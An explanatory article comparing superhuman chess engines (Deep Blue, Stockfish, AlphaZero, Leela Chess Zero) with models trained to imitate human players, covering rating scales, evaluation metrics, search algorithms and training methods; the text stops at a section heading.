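# Chess programs that play better than any human and chess programs that play like one

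## Two goals for a chess program and how each is measured

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually to win. Engines had overtaken every human player by 2005. Since 2020, researchers have also built human-like models, which learn from recorded games to choose the move a person of a given rating would choose, including mistakes. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) lists their uses as believable opponents, coaching tools that show learners what people at their level tend to play, and systems that flag games too strong to be human.

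The two kinds of program part ways in quite ordinary positions. Lichess is a free chess server that a charity runs on donations and volunteer work, and a sample game on Lichess's database page begins 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 e6 4.c3 b5. Black's pawn on b5 now attacks the white bishop on c4. Nothing defends the pawn, so the bishop can simply take it, and Stockfish, the engine that most studies use as the judge of move quality, puts White 1.18 pawns ahead. A beginner who notices the threat may well pull the bishop back instead. White did exactly that in the game, with 5.Bb3, and the lead shrank to 0.21. (This player was no beginner. The rating was 2100, but under half a minute remained on the clock.)

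If taking a pawn is the best move but some players retreat instead, a program built to win should take the pawn, while a program built to play like those players should retreat about as often as they do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) frames the two goals as the questions "What move should be played?" and "What move will a human play?" It introduced Maia, the first model trained to answer the second question at a chosen level of skill.

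### Policy, value and search

Three components appear in programs of both kinds. The first is a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position. In the position above, it might give 0.6 to taking the pawn, 0.3 to the retreat and split the remaining 0.1 among the other moves. An engine uses these probabilities as a first guess at the best move, while a human-like model uses them as a prediction of what a person will play.

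A value is an estimate of how the game will end from a given position. Some programs express it as chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and others as a single number.

Search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move, such as Black's replies to a capture by White and White's answers to those replies. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and uses the value to grade the positions it has reached. A policy can reduce the work by directing the search towards plausible moves.

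A program that has a policy and no search needs a rule for choosing a move from the policy's probabilities. It can always play the most probable move, or it can sample, which means choosing at random so that a move with probability 0.3 is played about three times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, allows behaviour between these two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T falls towards 0 the most probable move gets nearly all the probability. Changing the temperature can make the same policy play at very different strengths.

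### Strength and its rating scales

Strength is how well a player or program scores in games, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. The usual scale is the Elo rating. For players *a* and *b* with ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of *a* per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

If *a* is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap as a win rate of roughly 75%, which is close to what the formula gives. An expected score of 0.76 is equivalent to 76 points in 100 games, which could come from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. After each game, the rating system compares the actual score with the expected one and adjusts both players' ratings accordingly.

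The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating of 1500 therefore has no meaning apart from the pool of players in which it arose. Even within one pool, the scale depends on chains of opponents. Tang and colleagues note that some Lichess players are 2600 points apart, and at that gap the formula predicts that the weaker player would score about three points in ten million games. Nobody has tested this prediction by playing the games, and it is based instead on games among the players rated in between.

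Few or no such chains link separate pools. Lichess rates players on their online games, using a descendant of Elo's system called Glicko-2, which also tracks how reliable each rating is. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates tournament games played over a physical board. Engine lists rate programs that play other programs. A rating of 2000 means something different on each of the three, and subtracting one from another gives nothing useful. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that Lichess ratings are also not comparable with the internal scale that the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, use to rank its versions. The scales are easy to confuse. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, call opponents rated 2500 on Lichess "grandmaster-level". That rating marks the top 0.4% of Lichess players, but the grandmaster title requires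 2500 on FIDE's scale.

Lichess itself contains several pools, because it keeps a separate rating for each class of time control (how much time each player has). McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list the classes as bullet (1 minute per player for the whole game), blitz (3 to 8 minutes), rapid (8 to 15) and classical (longer), plus an even faster class of 30 seconds. Some games add an increment, a few seconds that a player gains with every move. When they wrote, the mean Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

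### The games people left behind

Nearly all the human data in this field comes from Lichess. Its public database held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess from January 2013 to June 2026, including 86 million from the last month. Each record gives the moves, the result and both players' ratings (labelled Elo, but actually Glicko-2). Since April 2017 the records have also shown the time left after every move. About 6% of the games, well over 400 million, include Stockfish's evaluation of each position. A second copy, Lichess' *standard-chess-games*, has a CC0 licence, so anyone may use it for any purpose.

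The collection consists mostly of fast games. In a set of May 2026 games that kept the natural mix of time controls, Dziwniel and Lu found that 49% of positions came from blitz, 38% from bullet and 13% from rapid. A human-like model therefore mostly imitates people playing fast chess online. Zhang and colleagues consider the shortage of slow games a real obstacle to modelling players who have time to think.

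### Predicting a move and playing like a person

Move-matching accuracy, the standard measure of human-likeness, is the share of positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the human played. Researchers take positions from real games and usually discard the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, as well as moves by players with under 30 seconds left. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their model Maia-3 scores 57.1% on filtered blitz games. Dziwniel and Lu ran the same model on newer games and got 57.5% with similar filters, but 55.5% when they included bullet games and moves made with little time left. A difference of two percentage points between models tested on different sets of positions can easily come from the choice of positions.

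A score of 57% is better than it may look for a model with so many games to learn from. *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) points out that most positions in real games occur only once, and that the same person might choose a different move if they met the same position again.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of players at some level find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six errors, with 10% making each. Even a model given these exact percentages cannot predict which player will make which move. Its highest possible accuracy is 40%, which it reaches by always predicting the most common move.

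Now let the model play. If it always plays the most common move, it never errs here, although most of the people it imitates do. If it samples at temperature 1, it errs 60% of the time, as they do, but it matches a given human's move with probability 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22. Two players of that level would agree with each other equally seldom. Lower temperatures fall in between:

| Temperature | Plays the best move | Matches the human | Errs |
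|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 32% | 27% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

So the version that predicts best plays least like the people it predicts. Something similar happens with real models. Maia's designers trained one version on players rated around 1100, and by the time of *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) it had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. Always playing the most probable move removes errors that are spread over many different moves, but it keeps the errors that most players at a level share, such as falling into the same trap.

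The highest accuracy possible in real chess is uncertain. *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), a hobbyist's account of building such a model, gives a guess of about 60%. Any ceiling depends on the model's input, because some apparent randomness comes from missing information. In *Otter* (2026), a study of another human-like model, adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over the position alone, and adding the time control and the clock raised it by a further 2.38. To see why, suppose that in the invented position half of the players have plenty of time and play the best move 70% of the time and each error 5% of the time. The other half are short of time and play the best move only 10% of the time and each error 15% of the time. The overall percentages are the same as before, but a model given the clock can now be right 42.5% of the time.

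Accuracy also considers only the model's top move. A model that gives the human's move 39% and another move 41% scores zero on that position, the same as a model that gives the human's move 0%. The probability on the human's move, averaged over positions, distinguishes the two models. It is also the rate at which the model would match the human if it sampled its moves from its probabilities, which is 0.22 in the example.

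This average is also flawed, because a model that put all its probability on the best move would average 0.4 and beat a model that gives the true percentages. Tang and colleagues use a stricter measure, perplexity, which is calculated from the average logarithm of the probabilities. It can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave a forecaster just as unsure, so lower is better. The true percentages give a perplexity of about 5.7. The overconfident model's perplexity is infinite, since it gave zero probability to moves that people do play. Perplexity is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, which is what a program needs if it is to sample its moves. It still does not measure how bad the mistakes are.

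### The size of mistakes, and the result of the game

Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. The retreat 5.Bb3 lost 97. To compare a model's errors with human ones, Dziwniel and Lu sampled its moves at temperature 1 and scored them with Stockfish at a depth of 12 half-moves. The human players lost 60 centipawns per move on average with more than half of their time left, and 136 with less than 5% left. A model can match the human average without making human-like errors. A hundred moves that each lose 60 centipawns have the same mean as 94 perfect moves and six that each lose 1000, but players who made them would be easy to tell apart. A centipawn also matters more in some positions than in others, since a pawn decides many level games and hardly matters to a player who is a queen ahead.

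Studies of blunders deal with that last difficulty by converting the engine's evaluation into a chance of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg looked up how often Lichess players actually won from positions with a given evaluation, and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered that chance by 10 percentage points or more. Other studies may use a different threshold, so their blunder rates may not be comparable. Any threshold also gives different labels to some moves that are almost equally bad. In the Lichess sample game, White's 11th move lost 303 centipawns and is marked as a blunder, while Black's 12th lost 288 and is marked only as a mistake.

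Skill calibration is how closely a program's results over whole games match the rating it is meant to play at. Zhang and colleagues had their program adapt to each human opponent's rating, grouped the opponents into bands 200 points wide, and calculated the rating implied by the program's score in each band. The calibration error is the gap between that rating and the opponents' average. If the opponents average 1500 and the program averages 0.76 points per game against them, it has performed at about 1700, an error of about 200. Because all the games were played on Lichess, the comparison largely avoids the problem of comparing ratings from separate pools.

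A well-calibrated program can still play very strange chess. *Improving in chess is hard* criticizes Stockfish with its search cut back for playing superbly most of the time and occasionally overlooking an easy tactic. With the right number of such lapses, it could score exactly 50% against players rated 1500 without playing like any of them.

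## Deep Blue and Stockfish: superhuman play by search

At full strength, Stockfish chooses its moves by search, the method IBM's Deep Blue computer used to beat the world chess champion in 1997. Hardware and ways of evaluating positions have changed almost completely since then, but the core procedure is the same.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has three replies to each. The program plays out all six combinations and scores the resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

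| White's move | Grades after Black's three replies | Grade after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.3, +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −1.0, +2.0, −0.4 | −1.0 |

Black wants the lowest number, so A is worth +0.3 and B is worth −1.0. White should therefore play A. The best of the six positions for White (+2.0) comes after B, but Black has no reason to allow it. This rule is called minimax because one side maximizes the grade and the other minimizes it. In a deeper tree, the program grades the positions at the bottom and works upwards, taking the highest value wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move.

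Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program examines A first and calculates that White can count on +0.3. It then turns to B, where the first reply gives −1.0. Black can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most −1.0 to White, and the other two replies could only lower its value. A is therefore better, and the program can skip those replies without calculating B's exact value.

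The name "alpha-beta" comes from two bounds the program keeps during its search. White is already sure of scoring at least alpha, and Black can already hold White to at most beta. Once a position's value is certain to fall outside these bounds, the remaining replies there cannot affect which move the program chooses.

How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it looks at moves. In the example it graded four positions instead of six. If it had started with B, it would have graded all six, because no reply to A gives a number below −1.0. The difference grows in larger trees. With 35 legal moves in every position, which is typical for chess, a tree six half-moves deep has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions at the bottom. If the program always looks at the best move first, alpha-beta needs to grade only 2 × 35³ − 1, or 85,749, of them.

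### Where to look and when to stop

Iterative deepening gives the program a good guess at the best move in a position. The program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the moves that came out best in the previous one. It also stores results in a table and reuses them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The repetition adds little time. With perfect move ordering, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6 (the square root of 35), so all the earlier rounds together take about a fifth as long as the last one. The program can also stop whenever its time runs out and play the best move from the last round it completed.

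Stopping at a fixed depth can also cut off an exchange of captures partway through. Suppose the last half-move in a line is White's queen taking a defended pawn. A program that grades the position there counts an extra pawn for White and misses Black's recapture of the queen. If a queen is worth nine pawns, the program gives a grade of +1 when it should be −8. Quiescence search avoids this by continuing past the fixed depth, mainly with captures, until the position is quiet enough to grade. At each step, the side to move may also decline to capture and accept the current grade, since a player with only bad captures would make some other move.

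Modern engines also cut short the search of moves that merely look unpromising. In null-move pruning, the program lets one side pass and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program drops the line. This method fails in positions where having to move is a disadvantage, which are common in some endgames, so engines restrict its use there. With late move reductions, the program searches moves that come late in the ordering less deeply, and searches them further only if the shallow result is surprisingly good.

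Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can change which move the program chooses. A quiet sacrifice that pays off ten half-moves later may look like a blunder in the shallow search, and the program may never search it further. Engine developers accept the risk because the time saved lets the program search other lines more deeply. They decide whether a given shortcut is worth it by having the program play test games.

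### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue relied much more on raw speed. The project began in 1985 at Carnegie Mellon University, where Feng-hsiung Hsu designed chips that only played chess, and later moved to IBM. In February 1996 the machine won its first game against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. The upgraded version he faced in New York in May 1997 had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, and could examine about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. He lost the sixth in 19 moves and little more than an hour. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match.

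The second game led to a dispute. Deep Blue could have won pawns with its queen, as Kasparov expected a computer to do, but it made quiet moves that left him with almost no active play. Kasparov resigned, and analysts soon reported that he had missed a likely draw in the final position. He found it hard to believe that one machine could show such judgement and then overlook the draw, and he suggested that a strong human player had intervened. IBM denied this, saying that its staff had adjusted the program only between games, as the rules allowed. Kasparov asked for the machine's logs, which IBM at first refused to provide but later published online.

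No proof of human intervention has emerged. A program that searches deeply enough can decline to take material because it finds that the opponent would get good play a few moves later. Kasparov's inference depended on the belief that computers take material whenever they can, so that restraint must come from a person. A person and a program can also find the same best move by different methods, so a single strong move that looks human is poor evidence that a person chose it.

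Deep Blue drew on human chess knowledge. Grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves, it could consult a database of about 700,000 grandmaster games, and its designers built its evaluation by hand from about 8,000 features of a position. The designers used all of this to help the program judge what was good, and had no interest in reproducing grandmasters' mistakes.

### How Stockfish grades a position

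Stockfish began in 2008 as a version of Glaurung, an open-source engine by the Norwegian programmer Tord Romstad, and volunteers now maintain it. It still uses an alpha-beta search with many selective shortcuts. In tests by Pohl (2026), who runs an independent engine-testing site, Stockfish 19 examined 500,000 positions per second on one thread of a laptop processor, one four-hundredth of Deep Blue's speed. Stockfish makes up for this because it is much better at choosing which lines to follow and evaluates positions more accurately.

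Until 2020, Stockfish graded positions with a handwritten formula that took account of such things as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type Yu Nasu had invented in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. The Stockfish team reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the improvement at about 130 Elo points, compared with the 50 that the developers had claimed for version 11 over version 10. The developers removed the last of the handwritten formula in Stockfish 16.1, and a network has done all the grading since.

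The network's input is a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a white knight stands on f3. Each feature has its own column of numbers, and the first layer adds up the columns of all the features that are present. A normal move changes very little on the board, so the program can update the old sums instead of adding everything up again. For example, a first layer with only three numbers might hold (12, −5, 30) before a knight moves from g1 to f3. If the column for a knight on g1 is (2, 1, −4) and the column for a knight on f3 is (5, −2, 3), the program subtracts the first and adds the second to get (15, −8, 37), the same result as a full recalculation. When it takes the move back to try another, it can restore the old numbers.

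The real first layer is much wider, and the layers after it are small enough to compute in full every time. King moves require more computation because the features describe where pieces stand in relation to the king. The current network also has features for threats between pieces and for pairs of pawns, so one move can switch more than two features on or off. Updating only the features that change still avoids a lot of computation, which matters because the search needs grades for so many positions. At 500,000 positions per second, the program has two microseconds for each one, including the time to generate moves and manage the search. A network that made each position take ten times as long would have to improve the grades enough to make up for searching a tenth as many positions.

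A smaller slowdown is sometimes worth accepting. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records a new network that made Stockfish slightly slower. The developers adopted it because its better grades outweighed the lost speed in games with very long time controls. They also speed up the arithmetic by storing the network's numbers as small integers, and the training of Stockfish 19's network accounts for the resulting rounding errors.

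The Stockfish team says that training used hundreds of billions of positions, all graded by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's small network learns to approximate the grades of a larger one that would be too slow for this kind of search. No stage of training uses human players' choices as the target. The unit of the final grade also comes from engine games. Since late 2022 the developers have scaled it so that an advantage of one "pawn" means roughly a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with most of the remaining games drawn. A person with the same advantage might win much more or less often.

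### Ten billion test games

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, and the project decides whether to accept it by playing the modified program against the existing one. Since 2013 it has run these games on volunteers' computers through a system called Fishtest. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time, or about one minute per game.

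Tests need so many games because most improvements are tiny. A gain of 2 Elo points means an expected score of 0.5029 per game, or 5,029 points in 10,000 games instead of 5,000. If 63% of games are draws, luck typically moves the total by about 30 points up or down, which is enough to hide the gain. Over 90,000 games, the expected surplus grows to about 260 points, while luck typically moves the total by only about 90. Playing each opening twice with colours reversed also removes some of the luck.

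Fishtest decides when to stop a test from the results so far, using a sequential probability ratio test. This repeatedly compares how likely those results would be under two assumptions, for example that the change gains no points and that it gains 2. Play stops once the results favour one assumption strongly enough. Bad ideas usually fail quickly, while a change close to the borderline may need tens of thousands of games or more.

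The latest release, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. Stockfish 18 had gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17. In Pohl's independent test, the gain for Stockfish 19 was smaller, at about 30 points. Stockfish 18 scored 45.8% against it in 3,000 games with 30 minutes per player and a five-second increment. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored 36.9%, which put it 94 points behind Stockfish 19.

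These engines are now so hard to beat that testers have to start them from uneven positions. Pohl uses openings that favour White, and in his 27,000 games White won 36.4%, Black won 40 games, and the rest were draws. The openings come from human practice, one of the few ways human games still influence the process, but the engines choose every move after that.

### Stockfish's rating beside Carlsen's

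Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating of 2882 is the highest that any person has reached. (He was down to 2804 in December 2026, his lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).) CCRL, a volunteer group that publishes several engine rating lists, had Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026, in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. If the two numbers belonged to one scale, the gap would be 768 points and Stockfish's expected score would be

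E = 1/(1 + 10^(−768/400)) ≈ 0.988.

Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2 points in 100 games, for instance with two draws and 98 losses. The same calculation with Pohl's rating of 3905 for Stockfish 19 gives him less than 0.3 points.

The exact number means little, since two respectable lists differ fourfold. Pohl fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rated the other programs relative to it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and says that engine chess has had no realistic human ratings since programs became superhuman. Other lists differ just as widely on a single version. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, another engine list, rates Stockfish 18 at 3612. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives that version two further ratings for chess variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares.

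| List | Games | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Schüle | Standard chess, 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move | 3612 |
| Banks | Chess324 (kings and rooks on their usual squares, other pieces shuffled) | 3829 |
| Pohl | Standard chess, 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move | 3875 |
| Banks | Fischer random chess (whole back rank shuffled) | 4093 |

The 481-point difference between the first row and the last doesn't measure how much the program improved, because each list has its own starting value, opponents, hardware and time control. An engine's rank on a list is more informative than its rating, but the gap between ranks can be small. On the Fischer random list, an engine called Reckless is 8 points ahead of Stockfish, which is within the margin of error. Comparing these ratings with Carlsen's would require games between engines and people, which are missing. Sweden's computer chess association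 used such games to adjust its list, but that was in 2000.

Better evidence that Stockfish is superhuman comes from a handicap match in August 2014. Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, played two games with advice from an older engine, Rybka, and two in which Stockfish started a pawn down. Stockfish 5 won each half by 1½ to ½ without its opening book or endgame tables. Four games are too few to measure the gap, but programs have since gained hundreds of points on their own rating lists. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play evenly with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game. No such match took place to test the estimate.

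### Best replies and human replies

Minimax assumes the opponent will find the best reply, however hard it is to see. Suppose White can choose between two moves in a level position. The first has a value of 0.00 because Black can draw, but only by finding one obscure defence. The second leaves White slightly better at +0.10, so Stockfish plays it, even though almost any sensible reply is good enough for Black.

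A person facing a club player might well prefer the first move. If the opponent finds the obscure defence one time in ten and otherwise loses, the move scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 points on average. The second move leads to a roughly equal game, worth perhaps 0.5 points between players of similar strength. To make this comparison, a program needs an estimate of how likely the opponent is to play each reply, which neither Stockfish's search nor its evaluation provides. This hardly hurts Stockfish's results against people, since a club player will make plenty of other mistakes.

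Stockfish also chooses its own moves without considering how hard the resulting position would be for a person to play. A person who is a rook ahead will often exchange pieces and head for a simple endgame, but Stockfish will enter a wild position that requires fifteen exact moves if it evaluates the result as a tenth of a pawn better. In a lost position, it may give away piece after piece to delay checkmate by a few moves, while a person would set a trap and hope the opponent missed it. Its settings for weaker play reduce its strength without accounting for which moves people find difficult.

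Fishtest keeps successive versions of Stockfish from being tuned to human opponents. A change that made Stockfish's moves more confusing for humans would gain nothing in the tests, because no humans play in them. Fishtest would reject the change if it made Stockfish even a few Elo points weaker than the previous version.

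## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero: superhuman play without human games

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without grandmaster advice, handwritten evaluation or human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned everything else through self-play, which means training on games it played against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to Go and shogi, but each game needed its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

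### The self-play loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position it gives a policy, **p**, and a value, v, which runs from −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) to +1 (a certain win). A draw counts as 0, so a value of 0.12 means an expected score of 0.56 points. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which uses the network's policy and value to decide where to look.
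2. The search produces new move probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the policy it started from, because the search has examined what happens after each move. The program chooses its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result, z, for every position: +1 if the side to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and v moves towards z. The next games use the adjusted network.

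At first the policy and value are useless, but the rules still determine who has won. A side with an extra queen wins more often even when both sides play badly, so the value starts to rate positions with extra material more highly. The search then steers towards such positions, and the policy learns to give higher probability to moves that win material. Each improvement makes the next batch of games more informative.

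The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million training games in about nine hours. It generated them on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A single TPU would have needed about five years. In test games with one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

### How the search chooses where to look

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one position at a time. Each pass, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the value back along the path, changing its sign at every half-move because what is good for one side is bad for the other. Earlier programs of this type estimated a position's value by finishing the game with random moves, hence the name "Monte Carlo", but AlphaZero uses the network's value instead.

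At each position on the way down, the program takes the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value from the simulations that have tried move a, and P(a) is the move's probability in the policy. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and c controls how much the program explores. The second part is a bonus for moves that have a high probability in the policy but few simulations so far.

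Suppose that 100 simulations have already passed through a position with three candidate moves, and that c = 1:

| Move | Policy P | Visits N(a) | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 10/26 = 0.115 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.167 | 0.247 |

The next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position worth −0.50, B's average falls to (25 × 0.15 − 0.50)/26 = 0.125 and its total to 0.237. C then has the highest total, so the following simulation tries C, although the policy gave it a probability of only 10%.

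AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. If B's average recovers to 0.15 and the other averages stay the same, the rule divides those simulations into roughly 256 for A, 512 for B and 32 for C. The search has reversed the policy's order of A and B, so in a match the program would play B, the move with the most visits.

Training games need variety, because a program that always played the move it rated highest might never discover that another move was better. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs in which the program added random noise to the policy and sampled the first thirty half-moves of each game.

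AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Stockfish's minimax search passes a single evaluation up from the bottom of the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging therefore suits a neural network, which can be very wrong about an occasional position.

### The training loss

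The loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For each position it is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in the value. If the network gave 0.12 and the side to move won, the term is (1 − 0.12)² = 0.77. One game is weak evidence, but over many similar positions, the squared error is smallest when the value equals the average result. For example, 30% wins, 52% draws and 18% losses average 0.12.

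The second term compares the policy with the distribution of visits in the search. In the example, 256, 512 and 32 visits give **π** = (0.32, 0.64, 0.04), while the policy was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The term comes to 1.03, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.78 if the policy matched **π**. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ, and λ sets its weight.

No human moves appear in this formula. If **π** were replaced by the move a human chose, the same network could learn to imitate people.

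### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero made headlines by winning 28 games and losing none in its first 100-game match against Stockfish. Stockfish's supporters thought the conditions were unfair. Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, pointed out that a fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time on easy moves to use on difficult ones. The version was also a year old, ran on more threads than its developers had properly tested, and had far too little memory for its table of stored results. Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had much more powerful hardware. VentureBeat noted that the results had not been peer reviewed.

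A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer match under different conditions:

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
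| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored results | 44 processor cores, 32 GB for stored results |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

In the second match, Stockfish used its set-up from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading competition for engines, and could manage its own time. AlphaZero's results correspond to an Elo lead of about 100 points in the first match and 52 in the second. The new conditions may explain some of the drop, but the first match had only 100 games, so chance could also have contributed.

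Further matches dealt with other objections. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. It also won matches that started from common human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 TCEC final.

The dispute over hardware cannot be fully resolved, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero would be very slow without them or similar hardware. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it did not need its hardware's full speed to win. The Stockfish it played still used a handwritten evaluation. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could test it against the later versions of Stockfish that used neural networks.

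### Leela Chess Zero

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as Leela Chess Zero, which appeared in January 2018. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the early work and adapted the program from Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open-source Go program. In place of DeepMind's thousands of chips, volunteers used their own computers to run self-play games, which they contributed to the training of a shared network.

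Within about a year Leela had reached the final of TCEC, which it lost to Stockfish 49½–50½ in February 2019, with nine wins, ten losses and 81 draws. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives a CCRL rating of 3444 for Leela in April 2026, 208 points below Stockfish. Such gaps depend partly on the testers' hardware, since Leela runs best on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

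Leela's code and networks are open, so researchers could use them for much more than competition. Maia's designers reused Leela's network design to learn from human moves, and Monroe and colleagues later raised Leela's rating by more than 100 Elo points with a new design that also works for human-like models. Researchers could also switch off the search and examine what one of Leela's networks had learned.

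### Putting the search into the network

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure. AlphaZero does this in every round of training, as its policy learns to produce in one step roughly what the search produces with 800 simulations. Without the search, the network can still play by choosing the move its policy rates most probable. It can also play using only its value estimates, by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leaves the opponent in the worst position.

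Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared these options in a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. Its ratings apply only within the tournament:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The networks had learned much of what search finds, but a few hundred simulations still made them far stronger.

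Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind also built a model that learned from Stockfish and plays without searching ahead. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicts Stockfish's estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction.

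People had played the games, but the network never learned from the moves they chose. A Lichess game can therefore help train either kind of program. A network can learn to find strong moves from Stockfish's evaluations or to predict human moves from the ones the players made.

The model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%. Few of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorizing them cannot explain the result.

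Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people and programs form largely separate rating pools, people resign lost positions where a program would keep playing, and programs may punish the model's occasional tactical errors more severely. In the tournament, the Stockfish setting that had supplied the grades was rated 2711, or 412 points above the model. At that gap, the model would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it.

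The model receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat an earlier position for the third time and allow a draw. It also had trouble finishing games, because when several moves all had a winning chance near 100%, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To address this, whenever its five best moves all had winning chances above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. Its rating of 2895 was therefore achieved with a little help from search in positions it was already winning.

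### Look-ahead inside a network

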